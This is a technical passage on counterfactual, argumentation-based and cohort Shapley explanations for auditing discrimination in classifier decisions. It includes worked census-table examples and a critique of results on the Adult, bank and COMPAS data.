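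NICE and DisCERN handle the first case well because they keep copying until both attributes have changed. In the second case, they stop after one copy. NICE reports whichever attribute raises the score more, and DisCERN reports whichever has the larger weight. If that attribute is the employer, the explanation omits race, even though changing race alone would also have reversed the decision. An auditor should therefore test race separately even after the output has flipped.

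Both patterns can occur in the same refusal. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) gives an abstract example with three yes-or-no attributes. It would fit a lender that requires every applicant to have a clean credit record, and also a guarantor unless the applicant is white. A Black applicant with a poor credit record and no guarantor is refused.

The refused applicant is Black and has neither a clean record nor a guarantor. Two accepted people are equally close to this applicant. Both have clean records, but one is Black with a guarantor and the other is white without one. Compared with the first, the applicant seems to need a clean record and a guarantor. Both changes are necessary, and race is not among them. Compared with the second, the necessary changes are a clean record and a different race. A third accepted person is white and has both a clean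 record and a guarantor. In this comparison only the clean record is necessary, because reversing either the change of race or the addition of a guarantor, but not both, would still leave the applicant accepted. Whether a change is necessary therefore depends on which accepted person the investigator uses for the comparison.

Barceló and colleagues instead explain the refusal through sufficient reasons, which are sets of the applicant's own values that guarantee the refusal whatever the other values are. This applicant has two: a poor credit record, and being Black without a guarantor. This explanation doesn't depend on a neighbour, and it reveals the discriminatory rule. A change can reverse the decision only if it alters at least one value in every sufficient reason, since any reason left intact would still guarantee a refusal.

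Finding values that guarantee a refusal normally means considering every possible combination of the person's other values. Barceló and colleagues prove that there is a shortcut for a nearest-neighbour classifier that gives each person the decision of the single closest person on file by Hamming distance. To check whether a poor credit record guarantees refusal, one can copy each accepted person's values and change only the credit record to poor. If the classifier refuses all of these altered copies, it refuses everyone with a poor credit record.

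To prove this, suppose the classifier accepts some record with a poor credit history. The closest person on file to that record must have been accepted. Change the record's other values, one by one, to match that person's. Each change brings the record one step closer to that person and at most one step closer to anyone else, so that person stays the closest and the record stays accepted, which means the copying test would have found it.

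This gives some theoretical support to copying values from real people, but the proof uses every accepted person, whereas NICE and DisCERN use only the nearest. The shortcut also fails when the classifier takes a majority vote among three or more neighbours. The check then belongs to a family of problems with no known method that is fast in every case. Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is equally hard under Hamming distance, even with one neighbour. In practice, the single-neighbour version is often manageable. Barceló and colleagues computed explanations for datasets with hundreds of attributes and thousands of records in under two minutes.

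### Why advice leaves out race and sex

Most counterfactual methods are meant to tell people how to get a better decision next time, which researchers call recourse. An auditor has a different purpose. Keane and Smyth give "if you changed your gender, you would get the loan" as an example of a useless explanation, and note that many researchers propose preventing the algorithm from changing such attributes. This makes sense for advice, because a refused applicant can save more or ask for a smaller loan but can't change their race.

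In the six-person table, the queried person and e3 differ only in race, so the explanation suggests changing race. The person can't act on that suggestion, but it shows an auditor what they need to see. If the analyst locks race, no differences remain between the two, and the method has to use another accepted person for the comparison. Suppose it finds a Black local government worker with a master's degree further down the file. The explanation then becomes "get a master's degree". That may be good advice, and the degree might even have reversed the decision, but the explanation leaves out that e3, a white person in the same type of job, was accepted with a bachelor's.

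Locking also removes NICE's guarantee of an answer, because the working copy can no longer become identical to a neighbour of another race. If the classifier accepts no one with the queried person's race and sex, there is nobody to copy from. The applicant would then get no explanation, which an auditor should treat as a warning.

Wiratunga and colleagues noticed this double role. They write that people can't act on changes to demographic attributes, but that finding such changes can still reveal unfair practices, and they let every attribute change in their experiments. *PreCoF* (Goethals, Martens and Calders, 2024) uses counterfactual explanations to look for discrimination, by finding attributes that appear more often in the explanations for a protected group than in those for everyone else. If short working hours often appeared in explanations for women but seldom in those for men, the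 classifier's use of hours would be worth examining, even if the classifier had no column for sex.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) takes a different approach to the same kind of classifier. The method changes refused people's records until the classifier accepts them, and uses a second classifier to predict each person's sex before and after the changes. If the prediction often switches from female to male, acceptance depends partly on having a record more typical of men. On some datasets, this measure still showed discrimination in models trained to reduce it.

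Allowing race or sex to change can produce unrealistic records. In the Adult dataset, changing only a married woman's sex produces a man whose "relationship" is still wife. The classifier will return an output, but its training data probably included no one like that, so the output may be poor evidence of how it treats real men. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, make the same objection to changing an applicant's race but not their postcode. A causal model could adjust the postcode too, but they consider such models difficult to build accurately.

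They look instead for a real person from the other group with the same true outcome, such as repaying a loan, and the most similar income, credit score and other financial attributes. If the closest match is too different, they leave the person unmatched. They then compare how much each attribute contributed to the two predictions. On German credit records, the Adult dataset and US mortgage data, they found that models which met the usual tests of equal outcomes could still rely on different attributes for people in different groups. For example, a lender might approve a man mainly for his credit score and a similar woman mainly for her employment history. A search for similar people with different decisions would never compare these two, because both got the loan.

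## Weighing differences across several neighbours

An explanation based on comparing the refused person with one accepted person can change when the investigator picks a different accepted person. Waller and colleagues reduce this dependence by combining the differences between the refused person and all the accepted people among their *k* nearest neighbours.

### A graph of attribute-value pairs

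The method comes from argumentation theory, which models a debate as a graph. Each node is an argument, and each arrow is an attack by one argument on another. The calculation ignores the content of the arguments and uses only the pattern of attacks. In this case the arguments are attribute-value pairs, and the method works as follows:

1. Collect every attribute-value pair that the queried person or any of the *k* neighbours has, and give each an initial weight of 1.
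2. For each unlike neighbour, list the difference attributes. All the neighbour's pairs attack the queried person's pair for each attribute on that list.
3. Give each attack a strength between 0 and 1, based on how many neighbours support it.
4. Reduce the weight of each pair according to the attacks on it, and repeat until the weights settle.
5. Report the pair with the lowest final weight as the reason for the refusal, or several pairs if they tie.

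The weight can be read as a measure of how well the claim "this attribute had nothing to do with the refusal" holds up. Every accepted neighbour with a different value counts against that claim, so the weakest pair is the reason.

In step 2, a neighbour's pairs all attack, including those the queried person shares. In the six-person census table, e1 has a private employer and a bachelor's degree, and is white. The queried person works for local government, so all three of e1's pairs attack (employer, Local-gov), including the bachelor's degree, which both people have. Waller and colleagues include shared pairs to allow for refusals that depend on a combination of attributes.

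The strength of an attack is a share of the *k* neighbours. If pair *b* is (*z*₁, *v*₁) and its target *a* is the queried person's value for attribute *z*₂, then

π(*b*, *a*) = (number of neighbours who have value *v*₁ for *z*₁ and differ from the queried person on *z*₂) / *k*

For example, e1 and e4 are the only neighbours who don't work for local government. Both are white, so (race, White) attacks (employer, Local-gov) with strength 2/5. Only e1 has a bachelor's degree, so (education, Bachelors) attacks it with strength 1/5. The complete set of attacks is:

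| Attacking pair | On Local-gov | On Bachelors | On Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| Local-gov | | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Bachelors | 1/5 | | 2/5 |
| HS-grad | | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Masters | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| White | 2/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| **Total** | **6/5** | **9/5** | **15/5** |

### From attacks to final weights

Many rules can turn attacks into weights. In *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks*, Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues list 15 principles that such a rule might satisfy. For example, an argument without attackers should keep its initial weight, and a stronger attacker should reduce an argument's weight more than a weaker one. Some of the principles conflict, because a rule has to settle whether one strong attacker matters more than several weak ones. They suggest that we would probably believe one winner of the Fields medal (a top prize in mathematics)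 over three students in a debate that requires expertise, but that the number of followers may matter more than who they are in a debate about the best YouTuber.

One of their rules considers only the strongest attacker, so no argument can lose more than half its weight. It would be useless here without attack strengths. White keeps its full weight of 1 and attacks all three of the queried person's pairs, so all three would end at exactly 0.5. Waller and colleagues chose a rule that takes account of both the number and the strength of attacks, called the weighted h-Categorizer:

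*s*ₙ₊₁(*a*) = σ(*a*) / (1 + Σ π(*b*, *a*) · *s*ₙ(*b*))

Here σ(*a*) is the initial weight of pair *a*, which is always 1, and *s*ₙ(*a*) is its weight after *n* rounds. The sum runs over all pairs *b* that attack *a*. Under this rule, several weak attackers can lower a pair's weight as much as one strong attacker. If every attack has full strength, two attackers of weight 0.5 reduce their target's weight to 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, and so does one attacker of weight 1.

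The calculation needs several rounds because some of the queried person's pairs attack each other. Bachelors attacks Local-gov because of e1, and Local-gov attacks Bachelors because of e2 and e5, so the weight of each depends on the weight of the other.

In the first round every attacker still has weight 1, and Local-gov falls to 1/(1 + 6/5) = 0.455. Bachelors falls to 0.357 in the same round, which makes its attack on Local-gov less damaging in the next one. Local-gov therefore recovers slightly, to 1/(1 + 2/5 + 1/5 + 2/5 + 0.357/5) = 0.483. After that the weights barely move:

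| | Local-gov | Bachelors | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Round 1 | 0.455 | 0.357 | 0.250 |
| Round 2 | 0.483 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Round 3 | 0.481 | 0.386 | 0.290 |
| **Final weight** | **0.48** | **0.39** | **0.29** |

The other four pairs have no attackers and keep a weight of 1. The race pair, Black, is the weakest, so the method gives race as the reason. The weights always converge. In experiments, Waller and colleagues stopped updating the weights once none changed by 0.01 or more between rounds, and treated two weights as tied if they matched to two decimal places.

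Waller and colleagues prove three properties of the result. First, only the queried person's own pairs can lose weight. Second, if all the neighbours got the same decision as the queried person, no pair loses weight. All the pairs then tie at 1, so the definition, read literally, would return every pair in the graph. Waller and colleagues instead call such a person consistent with their neighbours and give no reason. Third, if the accepted neighbours all differ from the queried person on one attribute, and everyone matches on all the others, that attribute is the only reason.

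### Mostly a count

The totals in the table of attacks follow a simple pattern. Each accepted neighbour who differs on an attribute contributes all of their pairs to the attack, one for each attribute in the file, and each contributes 1/*k*. If there are *p* attributes, and *m* of the *k* neighbours differ on the one in question, the total strength of the attack is

*p* × *m*/*k*

For employer this is 3 × 2/5, for education 3 × 3/5 and for race 3 × 5/5. The number of attributes is the same for every pair, so the first round ranks the attributes by how many accepted neighbours differ on them, which readers can count in the table (two, three and five).

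Later rounds usually don't change this order. Waller and colleagues also tried a different rule for the weights, the Quadratic Energy Model, and found the same weakest pairs for every person in their experiments. This is expected if the count mostly determines which pairs are weakest.

The final weights are harder to interpret than the count because they depend on the number of attributes. Suppose a file has 12 attributes and only one of the five neighbours was accepted. If that neighbour differs from the queried person on only one attribute, and the refused neighbours don't differ on it, that attribute's final weight is 1/(1 + 12/5) = 0.29. Race has the same weight in the six-person table, even though all five neighbours there were accepted and differ on it. Weights are therefore useful for ranking one person's attributes, but comparing them across files is meaningless.

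Later rounds sometimes change the order, usually for the worse. An accepted neighbour's contribution to an attack is the sum of the weights of their pairs, divided by *k*. A value that the queried person lacks always weighs 1, while a shared value may weigh less, so neighbours with *more* differences have more influence. In the six-person table, e4, who differs on everything, contributes 3/5 to the attack on Black. e3, who matches on everything except race, contributes only 1.87/5, the least of the five, although e3 is the best comparison in the table.

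With more attributes, this can reverse the result. Suppose a file has five attributes and a Black applicant has five accepted neighbours. Three are white and match the applicant on everything else, which makes them nearly perfect comparisons. The other two are Black and differ on all four remaining attributes. Three neighbours therefore differ from the applicant on race, and only two differ on each of the other attributes. But the final weight of race is 0.41, and the weight of each of the other four attributes is 0.36. The method reports those four as the reasons and leaves out race.

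Such a mix of very close and rather distant neighbours is probably uncommon, but an investigator can avoid the problem by counting differences. The investigator could also give each accepted neighbour one vote and split it equally among the attributes on which that neighbour differs from the person refused. In this example, race would get three votes and the other attributes half a vote each.

The order can't change if every accepted neighbour differs on the same attribute, as with race in the six-person table. Everyone who contributes to an attack on another attribute contributes the same amount to the attack on this one, so no other pair can end up weaker than this attribute's. The third property above therefore also holds when neighbours differ in other ways too, provided that the attack strengths count only accepted people.

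Using all of a neighbour's pairs doesn't help much to identify combinations either, since the output is still a list of single pairs. If a classifier refuses only Black women, a Black woman's nearest accepted neighbours might be a white woman and a Black man, so her race and sex tie. If a classifier refuses all Black people and all women, her accepted neighbours are white men, and her race and sex tie again. The method gives the same two reasons in both cases, even though changing either attribute would get her accepted by the first classifier and the second would require changing both. In *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (2025), Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues planted a bias against Black women in a classifier, and the method identified none of the cases.

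### Refused neighbours in the formula

In the published definitions, an attack can arise only from a neighbour with the opposite decision, but the formula for its strength counts all neighbours with the relevant values, including refused ones. This makes no difference in the six-person table, where all five neighbours were accepted.

Suppose, though, that e1 had been refused. (employer, Private) would still attack (employer, Local-gov), because e4 has a private employer and was accepted. The printed formula would still give the attack a strength of 2/5, since e1 and e4 both have private employers. But the strength should be 1/5, because e4 would be the only accepted neighbour supporting the attack.

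If a white neighbour is refused, the case that race explains the decision should become weaker. But with the printed formula, White still attacks Black with strength 5/5, and the final weight of Black stays at 0.29. If the formula counts only accepted neighbours, the weight rises to 0.33. Race remains the weakest pair under both versions, but with different neighbours the difference between them can change the reason given for the refusal.

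Suppose a file records only employer and race, and a Black local government worker is refused. The five neighbours are:

| Neighbours | Employer | Race | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Local-gov | White | + |
| One person | Private | Black | + |
| Two people | Private | Black | − |

Two accepted people differ from the queried person in race, and one differs in employer. If only accepted neighbours count, the final weights are 0.59 for Black and 0.76 for Local-gov, so race is the reason because it has the lower weight. Under the printed formula, the two refused private employees also add to the attack on Local-gov. Its weight falls to 0.51, below the 0.62 for Black, so the employer becomes the reason. But those two people were refused even though they had private employers, which is evidence against the employer being the reason.

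The same formula appears in Waller's shorter account of the method in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023). The mistake may be only in the text, since one of the experiments below suggests that the program counted correctly.

### Results on census and bank records

Waller and colleagues tried the method on the Adult dataset. They removed records with missing values and two columns that weren't useful (a survey weight and a duplicate of education), and sorted numbers into bands. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on 80% of the records. It correctly classified 85% of the other 9,045 people, who formed the test set. They compared each of the 7,252 people it predicted to earn less than $50,000 with the five nearest people in the test set.

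For 70% of the queries, all five neighbours also had a negative prediction, so the method produced no result. Being female was the weakest pair, or tied for weakest, in 595 queries (8.2%). Being male was the weakest in 130 (1.8%). Waller and colleagues report results only for sex and race. These can account for little more than half of the queries with at least one accepted neighbour, so for many people the weakest pair must have been something else, such as their education or occupation.

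These percentages are shares of all 7,252 queries, not just those about women, so they don't show how often the method attributed a woman's negative prediction to her sex. Waller and colleagues don't report how many of the queried people belonged to each group. As a rough estimate, the last column of this table assumes that the queries had the same mix as the people in the file with recorded incomes below the cut-off, of whom 38% are women and 11% are Black.

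| Weakest pair | Number | Share of all queries | Share of the group with low recorded income | Estimated share of the group's own queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 595 | 8.2% | 89% | 21% |
| Male | 130 | 1.8% | 69% | 3% |
| White | 86 | 1.2% | 74% | 1% |
| Black | 245 | 3.4% | 87% | 31% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 64 | 0.9% | 72% | 32% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 28 | 0.4% | 88% | 34% |
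| Other | 21 | 0.3% | 87% | 32% |

Within each group, the figures are probably roughly 31% for Black people and 1% for white people. The gap looks modest as a share of all queries, where the figures are 3.4% and 1.2%.

Waller and colleagues treat these results as evidence that the classifier was biased against the people concerned. The row for Asians and Pacific Islanders makes that doubtful. They are slightly *less* likely than white people to have a low recorded income, yet the method seems to attribute the classifier's decision to their race about as often as it does for Black people. The rate is around a third for all four minority groups, regardless of their incomes.

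A likelier explanation is that they are minorities. Of the people in the file who earn more than $50,000, 91% are white and 5% are Black. If both the classifier and the distance ignored race, an accepted neighbour would differ in race from a white person about 9% of the time and from a Black person about 95% of the time. Race would therefore often appear as a difference attribute for Black people even though it had no effect on the decision. The actual distance includes race, so it selects more neighbours of the same race, but a small group may not have enough accepted people who are similar in other ways.

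None of this proves that the classifier ignored race. It had access to both race and sex and could have learned to use them. Logistic regression predicts from a weighted sum of the attributes, so anyone with the model can easily check by reading the weights, but Waller and colleagues don't report them.

Their second dataset, Bank Marketing, describes 45,211 bank customers, some of whom subscribed to a term deposit. They treated *not* subscribing as the positive result, so the 1,253 people queried were the customers whom the classifier expected to subscribe. The method explains why the classifier picked them out as likely subscribers, which is reasonable to want to know, but nobody had refused them anything.

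For 21% of them, all five neighbours had the same prediction. Being in the protected age group (under 25 or over 60) was the weakest pair in 112 cases (8.9%), against 14 (1.1%) for being in the middle age group. The paper's text reverses this comparison, but its table is clear. Being married was the weakest pair in 59 cases, being single in 68 and being divorced in 51. Waller and colleagues see no significant difference between these numbers. But there are far fewer divorced customers than married ones, and a rough estimate like the one for Adult gives 35% for divorced people and 9% for married people, so the smallest group again has the highest rate.

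The classifier for this dataset was also poor. It was right 72% of the time, whereas predicting that nobody would subscribe would have been right 88% of the time. The 72% is also hard to reconcile with the number of queries. The test set had 9,042 people, about 1,060 of whom should have been subscribers. A classifier that predicted only 1,253 subscribers could have made at most about 2,300 mistakes, so its accuracy should have been at least 74%. At least one of the printed figures is probably wrong, so these results deserve less confidence than the ones for Adult.

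### A planted cause

Waller and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the right explanation for every refusal. They added a column to the Adult test set and randomly gave each person a 0 or a 1, with equal probability. They then replaced the classifier with one that used only this column, accepting everyone with a 1 and refusing everyone with a 0, so the right explanation for every refusal was the 0.

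Whenever a refused person had at least one accepted neighbour, the method found the 0, either alone or tied with other pairs. The design of the test guarantees this result. Every accepted person has a 1 in the planted column, so all the accepted neighbours differ from the refused person there, and no other pair can be weaker. For the same reason, a simple count would have worked just as well.

The guarantee holds only if accepted neighbours alone contribute to the strengths. Suppose a refused person has one accepted neighbour and three refused ones, and all four have a different occupation from that person. The printed formula would include all four in the attack on occupation but only one in the attack on the planted column, so it could easily give occupation as the reason. With thousands of refused people in the test, that would probably have happened at least once. The perfect result therefore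 suggests that the program departed from the printed formula and counted only accepted neighbours.

With five neighbours, the method gave no explanation for 43.6% of refused people, because none of their neighbours had been accepted. It named the planted column for the other 56.4%, although the same arbitrary rule had caused every refusal. Waller and colleagues attribute the missing explanations to a limitation of individual fairness. If everyone similar is refused for the same bad reason, comparing them does not reveal that reason.

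That is true, but it doesn't explain why so many people had no accepted neighbours. Half the people in the file had a 1, so if the distance had ignored the planted column, each neighbour would have had an even chance of being accepted, and all five would have been refused only once in 2⁵ = 32 times.

| Neighbours (*k*) | Planted cause found | No explanation | No explanation if the distance had ignored the planted column |
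|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56.4% | 43.6% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 76.8% | 23.2% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 85.3% | 14.7% | 0.003% |

The difference comes from the choice of distance. According to the handbook version, the Hamming distance considers all attributes, which here included the planted one. A refused person with a 0 is therefore one step closer to someone else with a 0 than to an otherwise identical person with a 1. Once ages and working hours are grouped into bands, many people in the file have the same record. If a refused person has five exact matches who also have a 0, those five fill all the places, and the method never reaches the accepted people one step away.

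The same thing can happen with race or sex. The more consistently a classifier refuses one group, the fewer accepted neighbours come from that group. An investigator without a list of protected attributes to leave out of the distance could repeat the search once for each attribute, leaving that attribute out. This would take longer, but time isn't much of an obstacle, since the original calculation took under two minutes per dataset on a laptop.

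The lack of an explanation for 70% of the people in Adult is therefore hard to interpret. Some may have had incomes so clearly below the cut-off that nobody like them would get a positive prediction. Others, like the people in the planted test, may have been surrounded by neighbours with the same disadvantage.

### Why more neighbours can help or hurt

Increasing *k* could only help in the planted test, because the rule was the same for everyone and a single accepted neighbour, however distant, was enough to reveal it. Waller and colleagues note that a larger *k* makes the comparison more like one between whole groups.

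Real discrimination may be more local. A lender might treat men and women alike in most cases but refuse women in one type of job. Ayoobi and colleagues tested Waller and colleagues' method on both kinds of bias, with up to 200 neighbours, to compare it with their own method, ABIDE. One of their classifiers refused every woman in Adult and accepted everyone else. Another started from an ordinary logistic regression and refused women only where the regression already treated them worse than similar men. The table shows the method's recall, the share of biased decisions that it identified.

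| Neighbours (*k*) | Every woman refused | Women refused only in some neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

For the bias against all women, recall rises to 1.00 with 100 neighbours, for the same reason as in the planted test. All the accepted people are men, so sex is among the weakest pairs whenever there is an accepted neighbour. For the local bias, recall is highest with 30 or 40 neighbours and then falls by more than half.

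This is likely due to how the method counts differences. As *k* grows, the neighbours include women from parts of the file where the classifier accepts them, so the queried woman no longer differs in sex from every accepted neighbour. The neighbours also become less like her in other ways. An attribute with many possible values, such as occupation, will differ between most pairs of people who aren't close matches, even if the classifier never uses it. Sex has only two values in this file, so it differs less often by chance, and with enough neighbours occupation overtakes it in the count.

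An investigator doesn't know in advance whether a bias is local, so it is safer to run the method with several values of *k* and see whether the reason changes. If sex is the weakest pair with 10 or 30 neighbours but occupation is the weakest with 200, the larger comparison may have added people who are too different to be useful.

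## Dividing a refusal among attributes by averaging over matching people

The argument graph of Waller and colleagues ranks a person's attributes, but its weights don't measure how much of a refusal each attribute accounts for. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2019) proposed a method that does. It takes the gap between the queried person's outcome and the average outcome in the file and divides it among the attributes. Each attribute's share is called its cohort Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised the division rule in 1953.

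### How to split what a team earns

Shapley's rule was meant for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Suppose Ann would earn 10 alone, Bob would earn 20 alone, and they would earn 60 together. If Ann starts and Bob joins her, she adds 10 and he adds 50. If Bob starts, he adds 20 and she adds 40. The rule averages what each person adds over both orders, so Ann gets 25 and Bob gets 35.

For a team of *d* members, let *v*(*S*) be what the group *S* would earn without the others. The share of member *j* is

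φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* that doesn't include *j*, and |*S*| is its size. The first bracket is the fraction of all *d*! orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *j*, and the second is what *j* adds by joining *S*.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, members who never add anything get nothing, members who always add the same amount as each other get equal shares, and the shares from two separate jobs can be added together. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, find the last property more debatable than the others but still rely on it.

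### The six people again

In cohort Shapley, the attributes are the team. For each set of attributes, the investigator finds everyone in the file who matches the queried person on all of them. These people are the cohort, and *v*(*S*) is their average outcome. The queried person always belongs to the cohort, so it is never empty. With acceptance coded as 1 and refusal as 0, the six-person census table has these cohorts:

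| Attributes matched | Cohort | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | All six people | 5/6 |
| Employer | Queried person, e2, e3, e5 | 3/4 |
| Education | Queried person, e1, e3 | 2/3 |
| Employer and education | Queried person, e3 | 1/2 |
| Race, with or without the others | Queried person | 0 |

Adding the attributes one at a time always takes the average from 5/6 to 0, but the order determines how much each attribute contributes:

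| Order of matching | Employer | Education | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, education, race | −1/12 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| Employer, race, education | −1/12 | 0 | −3/4 |
| Education, employer, race | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/2 |
| Education, race, employer | 0 | −1/6 | −2/3 |
| Race, employer, education | 0 | 0 | −5/6 |
| Race, education, employer | 0 | 0 | −5/6 |
| **Share (average)** | **−0.06** | **−0.10** | **−0.68** |

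The shares sum to −5/6, and race accounts for about 82% of the gap. The argument graph ranks the three attributes in the same order.

Race's share averages different comparisons. When race comes first, its contribution is the gap between people of the queried person's race and everyone in the file. When it comes last, the comparison is with people who match on everything else, and in this table only e3 does. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, classify fairness criteria by the sense in which a protected attribute should be irrelevant. Demographic parity, which requires decisions to be statistically independent of race, corresponds to the comparison with race first. A refused applicant who suspects discrimination usually cares more about the comparison with race last, so an investigator should report it separately.

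### Why there are no invented people

Many methods for dividing credit among attributes run the classifier on records that mix one person's values with someone else's or with averages. Some of these records describe impossible people, such as someone who graduated from high school before being born.

Mase and colleagues use house prices in 506 areas around Boston to show how unrealistic records can distort an explanation. A method that mixed one area's values with the averages ranked crime as the most important attribute. They traced this to a mixed record unlike any real area. The model predicted a price of 14.17 for that record, compared with 28.38 for the area itself. They consider the lower prediction unreliable because the model had not been trained on anything similar. Cohort Shapley ranked crime among the least important attributes.

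A dishonest lender can also use mixed records to hide discrimination. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes work by Slack and others, who built classifiers that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the mixed records, so that the explanations made them look fair. This trick doesn't work on cohort Shapley, which only averages decisions about real people. Cohort Shapley also doesn't require running the classifier, so it can be calculated from a file of past decisions.

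### Weight for an attribute the classifier never read

The cohort averages depend only on the recorded decisions, so the shares are the same whichever columns the classifier used. If the classifier ignored race and refused the queried person because of their age, which isn't in the table, race's share would still be −0.68.

Mase and colleagues give a small example with three yes-or-no attributes, coded 1 and 0, and a score equal to the first minus twice the second, so the third has no effect. If the file contains every combination once, the third attribute's share is zero for someone with three zeros. If the combination (1, 1, 0) is missing, that share rises to 0.03, because knowing the third attribute now gives some information about the other two.

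They designed the method to do this so that it could help detect redlining, the use of something like postcode as a proxy for race. But they warn that a large share for a protected attribute is "not in itself proof of redlining". Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider this behaviour a defect. Someone checking that a classifier ignores a protected attribute could see a large share and wrongly conclude that the classifier uses it.

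Cohort Shapley is, in the terms of Chen and colleagues, true to the data and not to the model. A large share of the refusal assigned to race is evidence that, in this file, learning the person's race changes the decision one would expect. That is a good reason to look for a proxy, but it isn't evidence that the classifier used race as an input, or that it would have accepted the same person if they had been white. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether to change values or condition on them, and that the two approaches give the same results only when the attributes are independent of one another.

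A share of zero for the protected attribute doesn't rule out discrimination either. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the protected attribute is the square of the only attribute the model uses. Suppose that attribute is the applicant's score, and that people in the protected group score −1 or 1 equally often while everyone else scores 0. The average score is 0 in both groups, so group membership gets no share of anyone's score. But a lender who accepts scores above 0.5 accepts half of the protected group and nobody else. Calculating the shares from the decisions instead of the scores would reveal the difference.

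### Risk scores in Florida

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the journalist Julia Angwin and her colleagues published its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and argued that it was biased against Black people. Its formula is secret and race isn't one of its inputs, so outsiders can't test it by changing a defendant's race.

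In *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021) needed only the published data. They kept the 5,278 defendants who were Black or white and used five attributes: race, gender, age (in three bands), number of earlier offences (in five bands) and whether the charge was a felony. They coded risk scores of 5 to 10 as 1, a prediction of reoffending, and lower scores as 0, so a positive share is bad for the defendant.

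Race had a positive share for every Black defendant and a negative one for every white defendant. The average shares were:

| Attribute | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.067 | −0.101 | 0.168 |
| Earlier offences | +0.016 | −0.024 | 0.040 |
| Age | +0.012 | −0.018 | 0.030 |
| Felony charge | +0.003 | −0.004 | 0.007 |
| Gender | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
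| **Total** | **+0.098** | **−0.148** | **0.246** |

Because the shares add up, the last column accounts for the whole gap between the groups. The tool predicted reoffending about 25 percentage points more often for Black defendants, and race's share of that gap is 17 points.

The 17 points attributed to race may include differences in age and criminal record, so they aren't necessarily the gap between Black and white defendants who match on both. In a fifth of the orders, race comes first and gets the whole 25 points, including any part due to differences in criminal record. The bands are also so wide that defendants aged 26 and 44 count as the same age, so age differences within a band can be attributed to race. Mase and colleagues cite a study by Rudin, Wang and Coker that found no evidence that the scores depend on race except through age and criminal history.

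Mase and colleagues also calculated shares for whether each defendant was actually arrested again within two years. Race's average share was +0.032 for Black defendants and −0.048 for white defendants, about half as large as for the predictions. Subtracting the predicted shares from the actual ones gives about −0.035 and +0.054. By this measure, Black defendants reoffended less than the tool predicted and white defendants more. The differences remained statistically significant for both men and women when they repeated the calculation 1,000 times with random weights on the defendants.

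The error for gender was even larger. Being female had an average share of −0.085 in women's actual reoffending but only −0.002 in the predictions, so the tool seems to have overestimated the risk for women.

Mase and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair. The original model used more attributes than the published data contain, and they note that a missing attribute could change the size or even the sign of some effects.

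### A cohort of one

Race's share in the six-person table depends on a cohort that contains only the queried person. If the file also had an accepted Black person with a private employer and a master's degree, race's share would shrink from −0.68 to −0.52, while education's would grow to −0.19 and employer's to −0.15.

The method fails for someone who shares no attribute value with anyone else. Whichever attribute comes first reduces the cohort to that one person and gets the whole gap. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that all the attributes then get equal shares, whatever the classifier does. Employer, education and race would each get −0.28 if the queried person were self-employed and had a doctorate, even if the classifier used only race.

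This is a practical problem for numeric attributes, because few people share an exact salary. Sundararajan and Najmi tested a model that predicts the progression of diabetes using only three of ten available attributes. After they added tiny random noise to the data, all ten attributes got identical shares. Treating close values as matches helps, but the shares depended on how close the values had to be, and it was unclear which limit to use.

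With many attributes, even approximate matches become rare. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that averages over similar people can then be inaccurate. One alternative is to estimate the averages with another model, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does with large models built for tables of data, but then a refused applicant can no longer see who is in the comparison. Mase and colleagues prefer bands chosen by people to a second black box, because they think people wouldn't trust a judgment about fairness without knowing which cases counted as similar.

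The number of cohorts is another obstacle, since the number of possible sets grows from 32 with five attributes to more than a million with 20. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) offers a faster approximation that did almost as well as the full method on a physics problem with 16 attributes. It did much better than sampling attribute orders at random on a chemistry problem with 1,024 attributes.

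### Two attributes that always occur together

Suppose the six-person table also had a postcode column, with the Black person in one postcode and all the white people in another. Matching on postcode then has exactly the same effect as matching on race:

| | Employer | Education | Race | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without postcode | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.68 | |
| With postcode | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.37 | −0.37 |

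The people and decisions haven't changed, but race's share has fallen by almost half. The shares of race and postcode sum to −0.74, which doesn't match the original figure either. Kumar and colleagues prove this in general, and warn that two fairness audits of the same classifier could produce different results because one included a redundant attribute. A lender who wanted race to look less important could add several redundant columns to the file.

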